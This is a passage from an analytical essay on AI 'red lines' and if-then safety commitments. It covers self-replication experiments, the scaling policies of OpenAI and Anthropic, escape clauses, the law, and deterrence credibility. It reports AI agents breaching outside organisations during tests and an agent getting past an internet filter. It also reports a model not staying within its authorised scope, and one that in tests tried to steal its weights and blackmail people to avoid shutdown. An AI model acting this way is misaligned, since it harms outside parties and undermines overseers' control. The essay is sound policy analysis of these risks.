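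Deliberate incremental evasion may still be less common than people assume. Altman and Miller know of only a few disputes since 1918 in which a state seized another's territory in repeated small steps in peacetime, including Germany's expansion in the 1930s and the contest over the Spratly Islands. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because a developer passes a capability threshold in small steps just by continuing its ordinary work, without having to plan each step as a state does.

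A line based on what a company does can be easier to recognise than one based on what its model can do. A company either publishes a model's weights or keeps them private, and it either requires a person to approve each training run or doesn't. But these lines can also erode. *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, an essay from February 2026, points out that some early proposals treated an AI acting independently online as a clear danger sign. Developers now sell this as a feature. They added safeguards such as approval prompts, then gave users ways to turn the prompts off. At each stage people discussed permissions and monitoring, and they stopped asking whether to allow independent action online at all.

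The essay raises the concern that every ignored line weakens the next one. If an AI-assisted chemical attack killed dozens of people, the public might see it as one more crossed line rather than an obvious reason to act. Von Wendt replied that past failures do not make red lines useless, just as a murder does not make criminal law unnecessary. This is fair, but criminal law keeps its force because the police investigate most murders. Drawing more lines that nobody intends to enforce probably does more harm than good.

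### The argument over self-replication

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing scientists made self-replication a red line, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems had already crossed it. They connected freely available models from Meta and Alibaba to software that turned the models' output into computer commands, and told each system to copy itself. A trial succeeded if the system produced a separate, working copy without human help. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine.

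OpenAI had reported that its GPT-4o model scored zero in 100 trials of tasks related to autonomous replication. The two results seemed to conflict because they came from different tests. Pan and colleagues' task took roughly 30 steps, mostly copying files, writing simple scripts and checking for errors. METR's standard for autonomous replication also requires a model to earn money and use it to get more computing power. A follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), defended the original approach, arguing that it tested the whole process of replication, while earlier evaluations had tested separate subtasks.

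Other critics replied that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. People can usually contain a virus because it can't adapt when they repair the flaw it exploits, and the experiments did not show that these models could adapt. The wording of the red line also made it unclear whether the models had crossed it. It ruled out copying without explicit human approval and assistance. The models had no assistance, but they arguably had approval, because the researchers had instructed them to copy themselves.

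The February 2026 essay notes that people mostly debated whether the result counted and which definition to use, and paid little attention to what should change because of it. Much the same happened in May 2026, when Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that newer models could copy themselves to other machines on a test network. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quoted a security expert, Jamieson O'Reilly, who thought the result might look far less alarming on a real company network with even moderate monitoring. He added that files as large as these models would be easy to notice while they were being transferred.

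In October 2026, Anthropic researchers warned that small models might be able to copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices within months. In one experiment, they ran a small model across 15 inexpensive television boxes. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics said the experiments were simplified, the controlling model ran elsewhere, and none of this amounted to self-replication. Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) also presented the threat as less novel than it seems.

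The critics may have been right each time. A model that copies files on a prepared computer is not very dangerous, and halting AI development over it in December 2024 would have been hard to defend. But that means the line was in the wrong place, and almost two years of argument had not produced a better one. A more useful set of thresholds would distinguish a model that can copy itself when told to from one that can get past working defences, and from one that can keep itself running while people try to remove it. Each threshold could have its own response.

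Part of the dispute was about whether models would copy themselves without instructions, and better wording would not have settled that. Lebovic describes a similar confusion in the Cold War, when American hawks and doves argued for years about missile numbers and treaty loopholes but really disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted. They moved closer after the Soviet government accepted on-site inspections in 1987 and then agreed to reduce its land-based missiles, although the structure of its nuclear force had not changed much. A capability threshold likewise cannot settle a disagreement about how a model will behave.

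### Routes that a line leaves open

A line can be clear and well enforced but still fail because it covers only one way of reaching the goal. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, which was harder to see than a reactor. Outsiders learned how much progress Iraq had made only after the 1991 Gulf War.

AI developers have similar alternatives. A company could stay below a compute threshold by letting a smaller model reason for longer, avoid full automation by keeping a few people in charge of research, or divide a forbidden ability among several models, none of which reaches the capability threshold when tested alone.

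A state or regulator can respond by drawing the line more broadly, but a broader line is usually harder to verify. Anyone enforcing a limit on large training runs can look for large data centres, but enforcing a limit on every way of making a model more capable would require access to the company's software, its internal tools and the work of its staff. Such access to a rival state's project is very unlikely.

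### OpenAI's line for self-improvement

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has several of these weaknesses. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it works as a superhuman research scientist or if progress runs at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anterola and colleagues borrowed the second condition for their own threshold. Reaching OpenAI's threshold is supposed to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

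A 2026 critique argues that both conditions are met too late. One requires a model that already outperforms the best human researchers, which leaves little time to prepare. The other lets the acceleration continue for "several months" before it triggers a response. If that means six months, a company would make at least as much progress before crossing the line as it would have made in 30 months at the old rate.

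The meaning of "several" matters a great deal here, since Anterola and colleagues read it as three months, which halves that figure. Suppose that, at the old rate, the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months. That length would grow about 13-fold in 15 months' worth of progress and about 180-fold in 30 months' worth. OpenAI could adopt either reading without changing its policy.

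The critique also objects that nobody can measure the conditions reliably. OpenAI names no benchmark for a superhuman research scientist and gives no method for deciding when two improvements are equivalent. Even the best-measured trend, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training, is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the time it takes that computation to halve. If estimates of the 2024 rate and the current rate were both that uncertain, an apparent fivefold acceleration could be anywhere from 1.6-fold to 16-fold. Much recent progress has come from training methods and tools that are even harder to measure.

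Another clause allows OpenAI to reduce its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The change must also not meaningfully increase overall risk, but OpenAI itself judges whether it does.

According to the critique, self-improvement was also the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. Outside organisations tested the model for biological and cyber risks, and another checked whether it would hide its abilities. OpenAI has since given METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which narrows this gap, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

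The critique proposes halting development when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. It chooses two months because a good researcher might need about that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. It concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and may be too permissive, but argues that any concrete commitment is better than a vague one.

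This line is much more precise than OpenAI's, and a failure to halt would be easier to notice. But the line is harder to verify, because two months of work is far longer than METR's test tasks. The critique estimated that the line was roughly two years away, with the horizon doubling every 3.5 months. At that rate, starting from METR's usual estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model would reach two months, or about 340 working hours, in about 17 months. If METR leaves out the attempts in which the model cheated, the starting estimate is 71 hours and the line is about eight months away. If it counts them as successes, the line is at most about five weeks away. A company facing an expensive halt would therefore have good reason to argue about the scoring.

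The time horizon also measures only how well a model completes software tasks by itself, so a company whose staff directed thousands of less independent models could speed up its research a great deal without reaching the threshold. METR or a similar body would need longer tasks and a fixed rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheats before a halt should depend on this number. Until then, the time horizon would work better as one of several warning signs that lead to an outside review.

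### Banning an outcome

Some campaigners want a line that covers every route. They propose to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work, but they define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay, argues that such a ban would fail as law because nobody could establish a violation until extinction had occurred, when no one would be left to enforce the ban.

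This objection is somewhat overstated. A ban on systems that *could* cause extinction is a kind of risk threshold, and a regulator could in principle apply it before any harm occurred. In practice, though, the regulator would have to show that a particular system posed this danger while the developer's own experts denied it, with no test in the definition to help. The definition covers every route to extinction, but it is so imprecise and hard to verify that a company could build almost anything and claim to comply.

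The lawyer expects companies to treat a ban on extinction-level AI as many multinationals treat tax law. Those multinationals stay just within the text of the law, and can prove it with audited accounts, but still avoid perhaps 80 percent of the tax it was intended to collect. A government can tolerate losing some tax revenue, but an AI ban that companies avoided to the same degree would be close to useless. Fines may not deter a company that can treat them as a business expense. The lawyer thinks the European Union's AI Act is a likely model for a ban, and warns that the Act's prohibitions apply to selling or using certain systems, so a company may still develop them internally.

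The essay instead recommends banning the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, with liability regardless of intent or actual harm. It models these bans on numerical limits from nuclear arms control, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium quantities to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export agreement, so none of these figures is a treaty ban. Specialists also dispute how much material a weapon requires. The comparison is still useful because the numbers are easy to check, even though they are partly arbitrary.

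AI has nothing as easy to measure as the weight of plutonium. The lawyer suggests autonomous replication, large-scale resource acquisition and systematic deception, but only as examples of abilities a law could name. Researchers have disagreed for almost two years about what replication means, and deception would probably be harder to define. The lawyer is right that a law needs something more specific than extinction, but it would have to do more than name an ability. It would also have to specify the test, the conditions under which the model takes it, and the result that counts as crossing the line.

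### The case for a vague line

There is also a serious argument for leaving a line vague on purpose. If a company knows the limit is 40 hours, it can build a model that reaches 39 without being punished. If it doesn't know the limit, it may stop much earlier. Vague wording can also help governments agree when they would never settle on a number, and it lets a state avoid committing to a response it may later regret.

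Legal systems use vague terms all the time. TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like* asks whether the lack of an exact definition of AGI is a serious obstacle to a ban. A lawyer replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about extinction-level AI. People also have more reason to stay well clear of anything a vague law might prohibit when the penalty is prison than when it is only a fine.

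Another lawyer, who works in Tokyo, offers Japan's tax authority as a counterexample. The lawyer says it punishes companies that follow the text of the law while defeating its purpose. It publishes detailed answers to companies' questions, but doesn't consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. A similar AI regulator could reject technical excuses from developers who were plainly building what the law was meant to prevent. The objection is that multinational companies can move their most dangerous work to a country with looser rules, so the regulator would need international reach.

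The Japanese approach depends on a trusted official with the power to interpret the rule and punish those who abuse it. Most AI thresholds have no such official. When a company interprets its own threshold, vague wording gives more freedom to the company the threshold is supposed to restrain. Rival states can each choose the reading that suits them, as Israel and the United States did with "introduce". A state that wants to keep its options open can define the line precisely and be vague about its response.

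Where a capable regulator exists, it can combine a precise limit with some discretion. An American ban on large ammunition magazines set a limit of ten rounds but also covered any magazine that someone could readily convert to hold more. An AI law could similarly set a measurable threshold and extend it to models that a developer had split up, deliberately weakened for testing, or could readily upgrade past the limit. Honest companies could plan around the number, and the regulator could still act against a company that designed its models to stay just below it.

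## What the response is and whether it comes

Even a regulator with a precise limit needs a response for when a company crosses it. Most AI thresholds have no such regulator, and the company that crosses the line also has to carry out the response. Whether it does so therefore depends heavily on how much the response would cost it.

### From extra tests to a halted run

More testing is the least burdensome response. It takes staff time and may delay a release by days or weeks. When Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

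Tighter access has a bigger downside, because it also blocks legitimate customers. The biological safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 rely on classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) describes the work behind them. Engineers had to build the classifiers into production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide whom to exempt, and persuade partners that sell the models to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

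Stronger security could halt research at a small AI company. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, says that some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter that meeting the proposed security levels might mean stopping research and moving the whole team to security. At the highest security level, even a large budget is not enough. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

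A company that withholds a release gives up sales of a model it has already paid to train. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that every response plan must include this option, because safeguards are often too weak to be the only defence. Halting a training run usually costs more, because it also holds back the models that would have followed. But a two-week halt may cost less than withholding a finished model for a year.

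A legal penalty is hard to place in this order, because the company pays it but a regulator imposes it. The regulator needs investigators and lawyers and may face political criticism for punishing a successful industry, but it doesn't lose sales. This makes a penalty easier to carry out than a halt that the company must decide on itself and that costs it hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Automatic or left to judgment

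A policy can specify its response in advance or let someone decide at the time. Most companies leave the most drastic responses to judgment. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks' commitments to pause contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. xAI says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

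Companies can also weaken such wording later. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August its framework said only that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change.

An automatic response leaves less room for motivated reasoning about what to do after a threshold is crossed, but it can bias the earlier decision about whether the threshold has been crossed. A company that would have to stop if it declared a crossing has a strong reason not to declare one. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as one reason for revising its policy.

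In the earlier example, a false alarm cost the developer $100 million and a missed crossing cost it $400 million, so acting was worthwhile once a crossing was 20 percent likely. If the automatic response is a long halt that raises the cost of a false alarm to $2 billion, acting is worthwhile only once a crossing is 83 percent likely. The written threshold is the same, but the developer now has reason to demand far stronger evidence before admitting that a model has crossed it.

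One way to reduce this problem is to make only the less disruptive responses automatic. A company could start extra tests and tighten access as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, while an outside body decides whether the evidence justifies a halt. This arrangement would still fail if the company could withdraw from it at will.

A party that makes a unilateral commitment can withdraw it. Anthropic employees and their critics have compared the company's policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, but Ulysses had a crew who refused to untie him. A commenter on Karnofsky's post objects that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

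Anthropic's record includes smaller adjustments of this kind. On 14 May 2025, the company removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its next safety level. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. In the policy's first year, it also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Both changes may have been sensible, but each brought a rule closer to what the company was already able or willing to do.

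### Escape clauses

Some policies include an escape clause that frees the company from a commitment under certain conditions. OpenAI's clause lets it reduce safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind added a related provision in September 2025, which allows it to justify releasing a model partly by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so it could fail to apply if a rival's model is equally capable.

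Anthropic later broadened its clause. According to GovAI, the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, the clause applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

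Such clauses rest on the same argument as the market baseline, that a second dangerous model adds little risk. But when several companies have them, one company's decision to lower its standards can free the others to lower theirs. A company must also judge how dangerous and how well protected its rival's model is, often with little information. OpenAI's clause is somewhat easier to check than Anthropic's was, because it applies only after a competitor has released a system. Anthropic's also applied when a rival was about to cross a line, so the company could act on a guess about work it couldn't see.

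METR's proposal would require a company that uses its escape clause to warn its staff and the authorities. Painter would also have the company tell the public that the danger is immediate, call for the state to intervene, and possibly demonstrate the dangerous ability to the government. He doesn't specify what would count as calling for intervention or how much the company should publish. These details matter because a company will think harder before using the clause if it must publicly call its own work dangerous than if it only has to amend a document.

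### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language. Anthropic kept its existing biological safeguards as an unconditional commitment, but turned its most demanding measures, such as security against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic will now adopt these stronger measures only if other companies do too or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

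Anthropic justifies the change mainly by arguing that if it paused while competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act. But its biology tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high, which left it with a weak case. The American government had meanwhile prioritized competitiveness and economic growth.

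Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves once that happened. He saw no way to provide it in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He expected a pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also argues that a company leading the race is in a better position to propose that everyone slow down.

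He objects to promising a unilateral pause in advance, because whether it would help depends on the political climate and on what evidence other people would find convincing. He does not reject every unilateral pause. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public but not binding. At the threshold for automated research, version 3.4 of the Anthropic policy calls for:

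- ambitious research projects on security;
- complete records of important AI development work, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour;
- systematic tests of how the company's models tend to behave;
- reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

These measures could reduce the danger considerably, but none of them requires the company to stop a training run.

### What the critics replied

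An April 2026 essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that openly abandoning a promise is better than quietly breaking it later, and doubts that anyone wants a pointless pause just because Anthropic once promised one. It mainly objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which made it harder for others to trust the company and for AI companies and governments to coordinate. A commenter on Karnofsky's post says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, but wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

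The old escape clause let Anthropic follow a less careful rival across a threshold, on the grounds that this would add little risk. According to the essay, the new policy goes further by letting Anthropic cross first.

Critics also question whether the attempt to build agreement failed. One commenter on the essay argues that Anthropic never made a public sacrifice large enough to show others that the danger was real. Another says that people had warned the company that its criteria were too ambiguous. A third asked for evidence that anyone had proposed clearer criteria that would have worked, and nobody in the discussion supplied any. The lack of evidence supports Anthropic's view that good thresholds were hard to write, but it does less to explain why uncertainty about whether a threshold has been crossed should lead to weaker commitments at the higher levels, where a mistake would be more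 serious.

The two GovAI researchers who examined the revision first reacted negatively, then became more positive. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. They also suggest measures Anthropic could have adopted whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

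Anthropic has a good argument against an automatic pause that might last for years, but a weaker one against having any automatic pause. It could, for instance, have promised to delay a release for two months while outsiders reviewed the evidence. That promise would have been much easier to keep and would have given governments and other developers time to respond.

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Within seven months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training, although incidents seem to have prompted the pauses more than the companies' written thresholds did.

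### The record for 2025 and 2026

| Date | Trigger | Response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed Google's early-warning level for cyberattack | Google sped up its work on safeguards | No halt announced |
| May 2025 | Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that biological risk was low | Content filters and stronger security | Still in force |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Release with extra safeguards | Open-ended |
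| February 2026 | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Release under the High rating | Open-ended |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI paused some training and held back its largest planned run of this kind | Two weeks for the pause; large run held until 28 August |
| July 2026 | Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests | Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
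| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls | Not announced |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Full cyber abilities only for a small group of testers | Open-ended |
| 20 September 2026 | An OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access | OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work on its most capable models | Open-ended |
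| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI shelved the October release | Open-ended |

The early responses left the companies free to sell their models. Newman and colleagues objected that Google alone had decided where to set its threshold, whether Gemini had crossed it and what to do next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex described the model's High rating as a precaution, as ChatGPT agent's had been.

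The Hugging Face attack was different because it harmed an outside company, one that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for models it was preparing to release.

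Anthropic described its own pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached the three organisations because the company had misconfigured its tests.

News reports linked OpenAI's September training pause to different incidents. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, linked it to an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

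### Did incidents bring firmer responses?

Incidents and failed behaviour tests did bring the strongest single responses. After most capability ratings, companies added safeguards and continued to release their models. After the incidents, they stopped training. OpenAI gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because behaviour tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its limits. The company had begun releasing the previous Astra model two days after giving it the highest cyber rating.

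An incident might have more effect for several reasons. Once an attack has happened, nobody has to infer from a proxy test whether it is possible. The attack has victims, and other people may find out about it even if the company would rather keep quiet. An incident also shows that a particular safeguard has failed, which makes it harder to argue that existing safeguards are enough.

But capability thresholds may still have mattered. OpenAI paused some work on Astra on 7 August because it could not rule out a Critical rating. The summer incidents happened as the company was growing more concerned about Astra's cyber skills, so their effects are hard to separate. An agent that ignores its instructions is also much more alarming if it can break into well-protected systems.

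The two Astra decisions may differ mainly because OpenAI had a suitable safeguard for the first model but not for its successor. OpenAI could sell the first model while filtering dangerous cyber requests from ordinary customers, but such a filter would not keep the successor within its authorised scope. On this reading, both decisions follow the logic of an if-then commitment, in which a company releases a dangerous model only if it has adequate protection.

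Anthropic's biological safeguards had been in place for about 17 months by October 2026, while the completed training pauses lasted weeks, so the safeguards may have been the larger total burden. Thresholds can also have an effect before anyone crosses them, which a list of what happened after each crossing would leave out. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without its policy, and Painter says that such policies lead companies to hire more security and safety staff.

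This short record suggests at most that, in 2026, incidents were more likely than capability ratings to make a company stop. A company could make incidents a trigger in its policy. Painter suggests that, as it becomes harder to find tasks that models fail, some triggers may have to rely on incident reports or on how people use the models. Such triggers would be easier to verify, but they would take effect only after something had gone wrong. They would suit small failures that give warning of worse ones, but would be a poor substitute for a threshold on biological weapons, where the first incident could be a catastrophe.

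### What the law adds

The law can punish a company that fails to respond, which no voluntary policy can do. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted, the Act gave the Commission this power from August 2026.

Providers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the Act by signing a Code of Practice. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. A commenter on Karnofsky's post cited this rule against his claim that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause under specified conditions. The commenter has a point, because a company that found the risks unacceptable would have to stop. But the company judges the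 risks first, so the rule will be only as strict as the Commission's review of that judgment.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it's unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act will also require developers to have frameworks and follow them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026.

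For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. If the company expected to lose $100 million by halting a training run, paying California's fine would be much cheaper, unless the state found many violations or the publicity hurt its business.

Punishing a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. A company can avoid almost all risk of a violation by saying it "may" pause instead of pledging to. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so its February revision did not necessarily change what California can enforce. To prevent companies from weakening their commitments in this way, a legislature would have to set some minimum responses itself.

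### Lines drawn in hindsight

Some people argue that companies should also honour "retroactive" if-then commitments, the promises that people would have made a few years ago if they had thought to write them down. In 2020, someone might have proposed pausing AI development if a model deceived people, pursued aims its developers had not intended or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done all of these things, at least in tests. Proponents say companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards, and resume only once those are in place.

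Newman and colleagues report that, during tests, Claude Opus 4 tried to steal its own weights and to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was not a major new risk and released the model. Expectations have shifted since 2020, when that decision would probably have shocked many people.

But nobody can know what lines people would have drawn, and it's easy to pick ones that models have already crossed. Even people who favour slowing AI down may have had later lines in mind. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, who had long wanted limits on AI progress, recalls that he would probably have chosen to stop at about the level he now expects AI to reach in early 2027. Some early lines, such as the one for self-replication, were also badly placed. A pause until safety researchers agree could last indefinitely, since they disagree about so much.

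On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing misaligned goals. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

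Anthropic had reasons for the change, but it could still report whether each new model would have crossed the old threshold. Any company that retires a threshold could do the same for a year or two, and state what response the old policy would have required. This would take little effort and would help outsiders judge whether the company had corrected a badly placed threshold or had moved it because the response was about to become expensive.

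## Why a threatened response is believed

A threat against someone else works only if the target believes the response will come, and ideally the target is so sure of it that nobody has to carry it out. A company, by contrast, can keep a promise to pause even if nobody outside believes that it will. Belief matters most between states, which usually have no court to enforce their red lines.

### Two perceptions

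Suppose one government, the responder, warns another, the target, that it will cut off exports of AI chips if the target automates AI research. The threat's credibility is the target's estimate of how likely the responder is to carry it out. The responder must judge how much it would lose by not acting if the target went ahead. The target cannot see that judgment, so it has to guess it from the responder's speeches, budgets, laws and past behaviour.

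The target can misjudge how alarmed officials are in either direction. Officials might be alarmed in private but describe AI in public as an ordinary industry. The target would then cross the line without expecting the cut-off, and officials would impose it too late to prevent the crossing, which would hurt both sides. Officials might also warn of catastrophe without believing it, and their bluff might deter the target until someone tested it.

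### When a response is worth its cost

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe the test that game theorists use. Others believe a commitment if keeping it would be rational when the time comes. For a red line, this gives a simple condition. The target should expect the response if:

perceived loss from letting the crossing stand × chance that the response averts the loss > cost of responding

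The perceived loss is the responder's own estimate of what it would lose by letting the crossing stand. Suppose that estimate is 1,000, the response has a 30 percent chance of averting the loss, and the responder would lose 400 by responding. The expected benefit of responding is 300, which is less than 400, so the responder does better by doing nothing. A target that can work this out will not believe the threat. If the estimate is 2,000, the expected benefit is 600 and the threat becomes believable, even though the weapons, the technology and the loss from responding are the same. The break-even point is a perceived loss of about 1,333.

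In practice the target is unsure how large a loss the responder sees. It might think there is a 25 percent chance that the responder sees a loss of 2,000 and a 75 percent chance that it sees a loss of 1,000. The threat's credibility is then 25 percent. If the target would gain 300 by crossing the line and lose 800 if the responder acted, its expected loss from the response is 200, so it goes ahead. If the responder could raise the target's estimate to 50 percent, the expected loss would be 400 and the target would hold back. The responder can therefore strengthen its threat by showing that it takes the danger seriously, even if it has no new way to punish the target.

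A harsher threat can be less believable. In the first example, the 400 might be the cost of air strikes. Export controls might cost the responder only 100 and have a 15 percent chance of averting the loss of 1,000. Their expected benefit would be 150, which is more than they cost, so the target should expect the controls but not the strikes. A government that threatens war over a danger it doesn't visibly fear will probably seem to be bluffing. An early crossing usually looks less grave than a late one, so to be believed, the threatened response must cost little or be likely to work.

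The condition describes when a target should believe a threat, but a target that believes a threat may still not comply. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, Saddam Hussein believed before the 2003 invasion that the United States would act against him, and he resisted anyway. A target may think that giving in would be worse than the response, or that the response will come whatever it does. Patell and Guest, following Schelling, therefore pair the threat with an assurance. The target must believe that it will face the response if and only if it crosses the line.

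### Does an unenforced line weaken the next one?

So far the condition leaves out later disputes. If ignoring one crossing would invite others, the responder benefits from acting even when it can't undo the first. In the opening example, responding would leave the responder 100 worse off. A responder that valued its reputation at more than 100 would still act, and a target that knew this would believe the threat. Scholars have argued for decades about how much such a reputation is worth.

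The traditional view, which Schelling helped to establish, is that a state that backs down in one place will face challenges elsewhere. President Harry Truman gave this reason for fighting in Korea. Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, tested the idea on German decisions in the 1930s, when Britain and France had repeatedly given way to Hitler. He found that German leaders judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. They believed the threats when the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany.

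Press, in remarks quoted by Dartmouth, argues that people will believe a country that has the power to carry out its threat and an interest in doing so, even if it has bluffed before. In terms of the condition, the target estimates the responder's loss, chance of success and cost afresh in each crisis. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer gives a psychological reason for doubting that reputation matters. When an adversary backs down, he argues, leaders tend to attribute it to circumstances rather than weak character, so they don't expect the adversary to back down next time.

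Press also observed, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"*, that leaders carefully protect their own record because they assume their enemies are studying it, yet pay little attention to their enemies' records. If he is right, governments have fought for reputations that their enemies paid little attention to.

A record of 2,332 militarised incidents between states from 1816 to 2001 suggests that other states notice when a country yields. A country that had yielded without using force in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years, after allowing for how often each country got into disputes. Some of the extra challenges came from the state that had just won, but even without those, a country that had yielded was still about 60 percent more likely to face a challenge. The higher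 risk persisted after a change of leader.

These are correlations, and a country that yields may be weak in ways the data miss, although the pattern also appears within the same pair of states over time. This pattern helps to explain why Press found so little sign that reputation matters in crises. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used an opponent's past behaviour to judge how much it cares, and they then discuss its interests without mentioning where the judgement came from. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over a colonial question. Someone who studied only the weeks after the invasion would have missed this reasoning.

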